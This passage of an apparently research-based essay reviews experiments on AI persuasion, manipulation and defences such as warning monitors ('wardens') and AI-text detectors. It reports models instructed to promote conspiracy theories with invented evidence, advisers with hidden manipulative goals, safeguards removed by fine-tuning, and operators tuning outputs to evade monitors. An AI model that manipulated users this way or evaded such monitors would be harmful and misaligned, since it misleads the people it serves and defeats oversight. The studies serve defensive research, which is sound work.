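ICEBlock, an iPhone app by the developer Joshua Aaron, let users report where they saw ICE agents and alerted others within five miles. Apple approved it in April 2025 after its lawyers vetted it for five weeks, according to the lawsuit described in Axios' *ICEBlock creator sues Trump officials over Apple ban* (2025). EFF, a digital-rights group that sides with Aaron, says the app had more than a million users. The contrast with Tor and the Beijing students suggests that people adopt a tool much more readily when it is simple and the threat affects them directly. The number of users does not show how accurate the sightings were or whether the app helped anyone avoid arrest.

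On October 2, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock at her office's demand. She said the app put agents at risk, while users of such apps told Fortune (2025) that they wanted to protect themselves. Apple told Aaron that information from law enforcement showed the app broke Apple's rules. People who already had ICEBlock could keep it, but Michigan Public reported that Aaron could no longer send them updates, so it might gradually stop working. Apple also removed similar apps, according to 404 Media's *ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App*.

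Courts have since limited the government's power to demand that platforms remove such material. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) reports an April ruling against these demands. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reports that in November the government settled a case over Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of ICE activity, after a judge found that the government's demands probably violated the First Amendment. Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) explains that the settlement permanently bars officials from pressing Apple and Meta to remove the app. The settlement does not cover ICEBlock, whose developer filed an *Amended Complaint* (2026) in a separate suit in March.

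These limits apply to the government and do not require Apple to carry an app. Axios notes that Apple has routinely removed apps at the request of authoritarian governments, notably China and Russia, where a developer has little hope of a similar court victory. A fact-checking or translation app distributed through an app store can be removed in the same way, even if it runs an open-weight model.

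### Chinese police and facial recognition

Facial recognition is most useful to whoever has the most photographs. Maximov's group had collected about a thousand. In 2018, a police department in China's Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Police also have cameras and the power to arrest, so giving activists the same software would not give them the same capability. The gap may be smaller with language models, since a person can check a rumour without a database of faces.

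*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases. In the three months after unrest increased, local Chinese police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras. Police departments that acquired AI later hired fewer officers, with a larger share in desk jobs.

It is harder to show that the AI then reduced unrest, because police tend to buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police cannot control. Some weather conditions make local unrest more likely when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. If AI helps the police, these conditions should increase unrest less where police had already bought more of it. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase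 in both AI and cameras cut it by about half. Facial-recognition AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect.

These results are stronger evidence than the single cases, but they do not come from an experiment. Places that bought more AI may have differed in ways that the checks missed, and the estimate for AI without cameras was only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. The data also come from news reports and include demands and threats as well as street protests. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

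Unrest also helped the firms that supplied the police. Those that won a first police contract after a period of local unrest released about ten more software products within two years than they otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting.

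## Experiments on AI that misleads and AI that corrects

An operator and a citizen can start from the same AI model, because arguing doesn't require a database of faces. The outcome then depends partly on whether accurate arguments are more persuasive than false ones. Researchers have tested this by having people exchange written messages with an AI model and measuring their opinions before and after.

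### One model on both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. In three of the experiments, the researchers also allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants rated how likely the theory was to be true, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false, so a model arguing for one was nearly always misleading the participant.

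The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that a research group had retrained to refuse almost nothing. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and its safeguards made hardly any difference. The fourth used newer models from four companies. The table covers all of them except OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories.

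| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims that were false when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
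| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Accurate arguments produced large changes in belief more often than misleading ones. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Misleading arguments persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while accurate arguments persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

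Participants gave little sign of noticing that the model had misled them. They thought it gave them more new information and stronger arguments than the model that argued against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more afterwards. They also found it less adversarial, which Costello and colleagues suggest may be because it agreed with something they already half believed.

### When truth has an edge

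People who are unsure about a conspiracy theory may know little that would help them resist persuasion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions with right answers, mostly in physics and probability. One asked whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants answered, said how confident they were, and then discussed some of the questions with an AI adviser that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one.

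When the adviser disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 81 percent of the time if it was right and 71 percent of the time if it was wrong. Nearly all of this gap came from confident people, because those who were right were hard to talk out of their answer. The gap was about 1 percentage point for someone 50 percent sure of their answer and about 17 points for someone 90 percent sure. An operator's easiest targets are therefore probably people with no firm view, which includes most people on most foreign news.

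In one experiment, participants learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they were told the correct answer after each question. By the last question, these participants followed the adviser that had always been wrong 21 percent of the time, and the one that had always been right 67 percent of the time. Participants who were not told the answers followed the two advisers about equally often (48 and 38 percent of the time, respectively, a gap that could be chance). People seldom get this kind of feedback in politics. Someone who hears a faked recording of a consul, for example, usually isn't told the next day that it was fake.

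Truth may also have less of an advantage when AI does the persuading than when humans do. In the last experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65 percent of the time when arguing for a true position and 33 percent when arguing for a false one. GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 percent of the time, although the study was too small to establish that the two gaps differ. The earlier experiments used GPT-4.5, which sometimes gave up a false position mid-argument. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations.

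### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive. They had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Telling them to offer facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added less than one point on a 100-point scale.

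The claims did not have to be true to persuade. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to offer facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. But an operator can invent claims without doing any research, whereas somebody correcting them has to find just as many true claims.

Small open models can come close to large closed ones at changing opinions. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good home computer, moved opinions by about 6 points. When a second model chose the most promising of at least twelve draft replies at every turn, the effect rose to about 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The best closed model tested, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. But the model that chose the replies was a version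 of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations. An operator copying the method would need similar data and a substitute for GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show that anyone with a laptop could do it.

Size mattered more for accuracy. Among open models that had all received the same training in conversation, the larger ones made reliably fewer false claims. A small model on a home computer may therefore be nearly good enough for an operator who only wants to persuade, but not for a citizen who wants to find out what is true. (Large models were not always accurate either. More than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims in one of the experiments were wrong.)

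### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI models changed opinions on British policy questions more than skilled people did, so volunteers and journalists may struggle to counter AI persuasion without using AI themselves. Compared with a non-political chat, ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations by 6.9. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation, on issues they had chosen themselves and with prizes of up to £1,000. In the same experiments as the debaters, the AI models moved opinions by about 14 points.

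Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and improved only to 9.7. The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. It had been sending 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

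Again, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. This is the best experimental argument for giving the public capable AI, because someone who argues without AI against an operator's chatbot will probably persuade fewer onlookers. The argument is limited to conversations, though, since a network that posts one-line comments cannot make 37 claims to anyone.

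The effects fade. A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original change. A September 2026 follow-up to the contest with experts, typically ten months after the conversation, found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to about zero. A single conversation therefore has little effect after most of a year, but an operator could return to the same people repeatedly, and these experiments did not test what that would do.

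### Corrections

Costello and colleagues also tested how well AI can undo the effect of a misleading conversation. Afterward, they told participants that the AI might have lied to them, and a second model then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. The first result gives an estimate of about 1.4 (19.2 ÷ 13.6) for *e*, the effect on each user in the formula 1 − *rue*.

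People outside a laboratory are unlikely to get a correction this good. The second model was given the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions telling the first model to mislead, so it could rebut the specific false claims. The correction came within minutes, and the researchers had just told participants that they had probably heard falsehoods. A person who asks a chatbot about something they half remember from last week has none of these advantages. Participants also gave their last rating immediately after the correction, so the experiment could not show whether its effect lasted.

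Other evidence suggests that corrections can be fairly simple. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied 2,193 Americans who leaned towards believing a conspiracy theory, and removed one feature of the AI's approach at a time. Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the replies made little difference. A single message also worked. Only forbidding the model to use evidence and arguments substantially weakened the effect.

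So a correction might fit into one reply under a post, and a journalist with the same evidence might do as well as the AI. But that single message answered reasons that the believer had just typed out. In the British experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 wrote about a political issue. A reply to a stranger's post would probably be more like the British message, because its author has to guess why the stranger believes the claim.

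### Instructions and refusals

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 11.0 points when it argued against them. The instruction reduced the misleading model's effect by about two-thirds and did not detectably weaken the correcting model's.

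Part of this came from the model not following its instructions. In 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really argue for it and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of the standard model's effect while making few false claims, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Fact-checkers would struggle with this, since each statement can be true while the conclusion is false.

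GPT-5.2 behaved this way without any such instruction. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told it to promote the theories and allowed it to invent evidence, but it argued against them in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. The other three companies' models complied at least 88 percent of the time, so refusal depends on the developer's choices rather than coming automatically with a capable model. Refusal may also not extend to other tasks. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, a later OpenAI model often helped promote state-backed claims.

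These safeguards work only where somebody who wants them controls the model. The accuracy instruction was part of the system prompt, which users normally do not see. Whoever deploys the model writes that prompt, so an operator can leave the instruction out. A trained refusal is harder to remove when the model runs on a company's servers, because the company holds the weights. Someone with an open-weight model can train the refusal away, as the operators of the CopyCop network did with Llama 3. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from a closed model. GPT-4o's weights are private, yet a version without working safeguards was available for the first experiment.

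A chatbot company that adopts such safeguards protects its users from being misled by its chatbot and gives them a better source of corrections. The safeguards don't affect posts that an operator writes with another model. They also give the company power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that suppliers can favor one side, even when both have the same access, by deciding which positions their models will argue for. OpenAI used that power against conspiracy theories. A company under pressure from a government could use it against an opposition party, and people with access to the model but no control over it could do little about it.

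### What people share and do

Changing a person's belief matters more to an operator if that person passes the belief on. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Misleading conversations had far less effect. Willingness to post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and both increases could be due to chance.

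This is the clearest truth advantage in the four experiments, and it appeared even though the two kinds of conversation changed private beliefs by similar amounts. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputations. That would be a serious obstacle for an influence operation that depends on ordinary people to spread its stories.

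The experiment may exaggerate people's reluctance to share false claims. Participants didn't post anything, and they had read an explanation of what conspiracy theories are before choosing one, so they knew they would be endorsing something with a bad name. A rumour that the water is about to be cut off carries no such label, and passing it on can feel like a favour to the neighbours. Operators with enough fake accounts can also do much of the sharing themselves.

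More generally, beliefs are an uncertain guide to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero.

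With so few versions to compare, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. But two other results suggest that persuading people really does differ from getting them to act. Giving facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

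An operator who wants angry supporters to take to the streets may therefore not need to change anyone's beliefs. Corrections, which seem to work by supplying facts, may do less to keep those supporters at home than the belief scores suggest.

### Hearing both sides

In most of these experiments, a participant hears from one AI at a time. In two of them, people follow an argument between two copies of the same model, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. This setup comes closest to a world in which both sides have the same AI. Researchers developed the method, called debate, so that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

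Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. After participants read a debate between two copies of GPT-4o and questioned the copies, their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. In other sessions a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time, and accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. When the single copy wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer, only 49 percent of them kept it.

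*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser ended at about 50 percent. Only about a hundred people took part in each version of the experiment. Each question had two possible answers, so people who simply guessed again would have been right half the time, and only part of the rise is clearly due to debate.

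Both results fit the more hopeful of the economists' models of competing persuaders, but most of the errors remained. In the second experiment, more than four in ten answers were still wrong after the debate, even though the model arguing for the truth was exactly as capable as its opponent.

Debate also gives true claims advantages that they rarely have on social media. In these experiments, the two sides had equal space, participants knew that the sides were opponents, and the rebuttal appeared next to the claim. Neither experiment included an operator posing as many different people or let participants stop reading after the first side.

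### Paid participants and people scrolling

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and in most of the experiments researchers paid them to concentrate. Conversations about British politics lasted nine minutes on average in the 2025 experiments and typically 14 minutes in the contest with experts. Costello and colleagues removed inattentive respondents before their experiments began. Someone scrolling through a feed has not agreed to discuss anything and sees a post for a few seconds.

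Both misleading and correcting should therefore work less well outside the laboratory. A 200-word message moved paid readers by about 7 points, judging by the figures for conversation and single messages, but most people scrolling past a political post of that length will not finish it. Reach also varies far more than persuasiveness does, so a weak post that a million people see can have more effect than a very persuasive conversation with a thousand.

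The loss of attention probably hurts correction more. People see an operator's post without asking for it, but a chatbot corrects a claim only if someone asks. Suppose a false post raises belief by one point in each of 100 readers, and five of them ask an assistant that is as good as the correcting model in the first experiment. It removes 1.4 points from each of the five, or 7 in all, leaving 93 of the 100 points. Doubling either the quality of the correction or the number of people who ask would leave 86. A tool that issued warnings without waiting for a question would avoid this problem if people left it on.

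## Experiments on AI assistants that warn the user

Several research groups have built assistants that watch a conversation and warn the user without being asked. Their experiments are the most direct laboratory test of the claim that public AI offsets AI propaganda, because one AI tries to steer a person while another works on that person's behalf. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls the second AI's role an "epistemic backstop".

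### How a warden works

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a second AI, called a warden, that monitors a person's conversation with an AI adviser. The person talks to the adviser for nine to eleven turns and makes a decision. After each adviser message, the warden reads the conversation so far and either sends the person a private note or stays silent before the person replies. The adviser never sees the notes, and the warden cannot block or edit the adviser's messages.

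The warden's instructions were to step in only for clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, appeals to guilt or pressure that grows when the person resists. Each note contained a risk rating and two or three sentences of advice. The warden was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash that played the adviser.

The 120 participants each made four decisions. The adviser was honest in two of them, chosen at random, and had a hidden goal in the other two. Participants' decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one.

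| Decision | The adviser's hidden goal | Fall in its success rate with a warden | Effect of the warden when the adviser was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of three funds | A fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points | It treated advice to seek the best average return as possible manipulation |
| Setting up a website with a coding assistant | Access to all of the user's personal files | 39 points | People often offered single files instead of a whole folder |
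| Picking a strategy to present to a board | A bold plan that the data did not favour | 38 points | People chose the better plan more often |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points (could be chance) | It mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates for steering |

The warden cut the adviser's success rate by just over half. It probably cut the effect of steering by a larger share, because some people would have chosen the worse option without being steered. If a fifth would have done so, steering accounted for about 45 of the 65 points, and the warden removed 35 of those 45. So *e*, the share of an operation's effect that a tool cancels for each user, was at least about a half in this experiment.

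None of the four decisions was political. Hiring is probably the closest to politics, and the warden helped least there. The funds had known odds, so the warden could tell people to stick to their arithmetic, but comparing two job candidates takes judgement. Arithmetic would also be little help to a voter comparing two parties' records.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with a language model in the person's place. Wardens cut the adviser's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent. The simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so these figures are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect the public. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut the success rate to 13.5 percent, and one as capable as the adviser cut it to 10.8 percent. Explanations mattered more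 than capability, since the adviser succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only announce a risk.

### The cost of overcautious advice

When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often than people without one. The experiment included only 240 conversations with an honest adviser, so part of the drop may be due to chance, but the drop in the simulations was larger, at 14.8 points.

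How much this drawback matters depends on how often an AI is trying to steer someone. If 20 of every 1,000 conversations involved hidden steering, and the warden performed as it did with the 120 participants, it would prevent 7 bad decisions and cause about 84. If every bad decision did equal harm, a warden would do more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five involved steering.

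The calculation makes wardens look worse than they are because some of their mistakes do little harm. A user who shares two files instead of a folder loses very little. Wachowiak and colleagues also used a standard model with a short prompt, and they plan to train dedicated wardens that raise fewer false alarms. Still, the calculation suggests that a warden should run only when the user has some reason for suspicion, such as an approach from a stranger. A warden used this way would have the same weakness as other tools that wait for the user to act.

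### Warnings taken from the manipulator's own plan

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, reported the largest protective effect. They had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on subjects such as managing money. The AI had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. About half used a chat window with a tool called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged each suspect reply with the kind of pressure it used (emotional, cognitive or social). Participants could click to see the suspect wording and its possible motive.

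Without DISARM, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less.

This is a best case, because DISARM took its labels from a plan in which the manipulative AI wrote down the tactic it would use before each reply. Smith and colleagues had first tried to label replies from the text alone. Two of the researchers marked 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more often than expected by chance. An operator will not hand over its plan, so the experiment shows that accurate warnings protect people, but not that a tool can produce them without the plan.

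The study also had no honest adviser, so it is unclear how many people DISARM would discourage from taking good advice. By the end, after the researchers had explained the deception, participants in both groups trusted AI in general less than before.

Many people who saw the warnings ignored them. In 40 percent of their messages, they did not push back. They disputed the AI's arguments about six times as often as its motives. Smith and colleagues worry that warnings could make people feel safe enough to stay in a conversation they should leave. The experiment could not test this, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

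### Resisting without noticing

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate model classifies the chatbot's latest message as manipulative. In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages contained scripted manipulation, such as flattery or a slanted comparison of two hotels.

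The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two read about manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. In the other two groups, the dog barked during the chat and showed a short prompt. One group could dismiss the prompt, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

Participants without help followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for those who could dismiss the prompt. The other three groups followed them 59 to 63 percent of the time, and their differences from the group without help could be due to chance. The effect was clearest in the hotel choice, where half of the participants without help picked the more expensive hotel with worse ratings, while 13 percent of those with the dismissible prompt did.

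The dog did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80 percent flagged none of the ten. Those with the dismissible prompt flagged about as few as those without help, and afterwards they did not report seeing more manipulation. Noticing manipulation did not always lead people to resist it. Participants most often flagged messages in which the chatbot claimed human memories or feelings, but they still went along with 73 percent of the suggestions in those messages.

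This is partly good news for defence, since a tool may protect people who never learn to recognise propaganda. It also means that surveys asking people whether they can spot manipulation are a poor measure of how well they resist it.

The dog was often wrong. In the group with the dismissible prompt, it barked about 13 times per person, about four of them at messages with no scripted manipulation. Human reviewers found manipulation in only 2 percent of such messages, so most of these barks were false alarms. The model behind the dog matched the script 92 percent of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80 percent of the time in use. The groups of 30 were also small, and participants didn't have to stay in the hotel they picked.

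### One warning before the conversation

A written warning might give users much of the protection of a warden without requiring a second AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that argued against their views. GPT-4.1 argued about housing in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, in the other. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that people can prompt them to persuade.

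The warning reduced attitude change by 48 percent. Telling people which side the AI would argue for added no detectable protection. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

The 48 percent is an average of percentage reductions across issues. The warning reduced attitude change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while people who saw no warning moved by about 8 points on average, which would make the reduction closer to a quarter. The reduction in persuasion alone may be higher, because the AI usually argued against people with strong views, and some of them would probably have given a more moderate answer the second time anyway.

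This is the largest of the defence experiments and the only one about politics, and it somewhat weakens the case for wardens. If a paragraph that is free to show removes between a quarter and a half of the effect, a second AI has to do better than that to be worth adding. No experiment has compared the two directly in people. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, telling the simulated user to be sceptical worked about as well as some wardens, though several wardens did better.

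Warnings do not always work, however. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. They chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. Shoppers picked a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time with the search page and 61.2 percent with a chatbot that promoted those books. When the researchers told shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", shoppers still picked one 55.5 percent of the time, a drop that could be due to chance.

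One possible reason is that shoppers lost little by ignoring this warning. The sponsored books were no worse than the rest on average, whereas the fund with the high fee was a bad choice. People also see sponsored labels every day. A warning on every political post might become just as easy to ignore, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

A general warning could also make honest AI less persuasive. The conversations that talked people out of conspiracy theories relied on the same kind of persuasion that the warning helps people resist. Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on an AI that was correcting a falsehood. If it halved the effect of corrections too, it would help people resist deception but also make their false beliefs harder to correct.

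An assistant that warns the user at least responds to what a particular AI writes. It also prompts suspicion that people seem not to develop on their own. Jones and colleagues found that people who had resisted an adviser's false claims were no more suspicious of that adviser later, unless someone told them the right answers.

### From a private chat to a feed

The participants in these experiments knew they were talking to an AI, but most of the operators in the takedown reports published articles, posts and comments under false names. A warden looks for pressure that builds up over a conversation, and a one-line comment from a stranger contains almost none. To judge the comment, the warden would have to know whether the claim is true or whether the same operator runs many other accounts, and it cannot learn either from the comment alone.

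Wardens are suited to operations that approach people one at a time. A warden on the target's phone could have read the conversations in which the group aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition tried to recruit people. Wardens would also suit conversations with chatbots that their makers have slanted. For an operation that floods a comment section, the nearest equivalent is a tool that checks posts or accounts, but the warden experiments provide no evidence about such tools.

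The researchers in these experiments supplied the warden, installed it and kept it on for the participants. Participants with a warden rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, which suggests that it did not annoy them during one study. But nearly half of the Beijing students who received only a free VPN never switched it on, and a warden that interrupts honest conversations gives people a further reason to turn it off.

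### Operators who adapt

None of the manipulative AIs in these experiments tried to avoid detection by a warden. An operator who expected one could tell its model to avoid guilt, urgency and open pressure, the signs that Wachowiak and colleagues' warden watched for. The model could still mislead with true but selective facts, as GPT-4o did when Costello and colleagues told it to be accurate.

Subtler chatbots seem to persuade less. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share of shoppers who reported noticing any bias fell from 22.3 to 14.6 percent, but the share who picked a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. An assistant that warns users might therefore reduce persuasion even when it detects nothing, by forcing operators to be subtler. Shoppers using the subtler chatbot still picked sponsored books almost twice as often as those using the search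 page.

An operator who can run a warden could also have a model write a hundred versions of an argument and use only those that do not trigger a warning. Attackers could do the same with the public detector for fake news articles. This would be harder if people used different wardens, because an operator would not know which one a given person had.

### Who would supply the warden

The company that makes a chatbot is in the best position to add a warden, but it has a conflict of interest. A shop that earns money from sponsored books has little reason to warn customers about its own sales assistant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore argue for a monitor that is separate from the chatbot. Such a monitor would need access to the conversation, which the maker of the chatbot, the browser or the phone could block.

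Phone makers could reach the most people by switching wardens on for everyone. In the invented example from the start, raising the share of phone owners who use a warden from 20 to 80 percent would reduce the operation's effect from 91 to 64 percent of what it would be without wardens. But a phone maker could also withdraw the warden under political pressure, as Apple withdrew ICEBlock, or let a government decide what counts as manipulation. An authoritarian government could then have the warden mark every foreign news report as an attempt to deceive.

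The Watchdog results make this danger more serious because the dog changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. A biased monitor might likewise steer its users without their noticing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a monitor "a second layer of persuasion" and want it to be independently audited. They also want it to run on the user's own device, because it reads every message and could learn which users are easiest to steer. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative suggestions and reported less manipulation.

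Running a warden at home looks more feasible than running a top chatbot there. In the simulations, one of the two wardens that best balanced protection against false alarms was Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Models that run at home are about a year behind the best ones, but if this result holds with real people, that gap would matter less for wardens than for writing or research.

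People would still need help choosing a model. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried nine open-weight models before picking one for the dog, and the models' agreement with the script ranged from 40 to 92 percent. The dog also ran on the researchers' server, because the model they chose has 70 billion parameters, too many for most home computers. Few users could compare models this way themselves, so most would depend on a consumer group, a newspaper or a browser maker to do it. With open weights, several such groups could test the same assistant, publish how often it raises false alarms, and check whether it flags one party's arguments more readily than another's.

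## Tests of tools that detect AI-generated content

A detector does less than a warden because it only estimates whether a machine produced a text, image, recording or video. It needs no access to private conversations, so journalists and ordinary users can run it on anything an operator publishes. How much that helps depends on how often the detector is right, and on whether the user needs to know if a machine made the content or needs to know something else about it.

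### How detectors work

Some text detectors measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable the words in a text are. A language model mostly chooses words that are likely to come next, so its text tends to have low perplexity. After "the minister denied the", for example, it will probably write "allegations". These detectors therefore treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. Other detectors are AI models trained on many examples of human and machine writing to tell the two apart. According to Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies through a text, while its rival Pangram is a trained model.

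A detector gives each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as AI-generated. Raising the threshold flags fewer human-written items but misses more AI-generated ones. Describing a detector therefore requires both the share of AI-generated items it catches and its false-positive rate, the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random AI-generated item above a random human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

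Most image, audio and video detectors are trained models too. They learn from large collections of real and generated media to recognise the traces that generating software leaves.

### The first text detectors

OpenAI released a public text detector on January 31, 2023, two months after ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) mentions automated misinformation campaigns among the problems the detector might help with. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the detector caught 26 percent of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human writing. OpenAI described it as very unreliable below 1,000 characters, and most social media comments are shorter than that. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

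Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays. On the TOEFL essays, their average false-positive rate was 61 percent, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, according to Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). People writing in a second language tend to use common words, which lowers perplexity. When ChatGPT replaced some of those words with ones a native speaker might choose, the detectors flagged fewer of the essays, even though an AI had now edited them. Using such a tool to find fake accounts could wrongly flag many real people who write in a second language.

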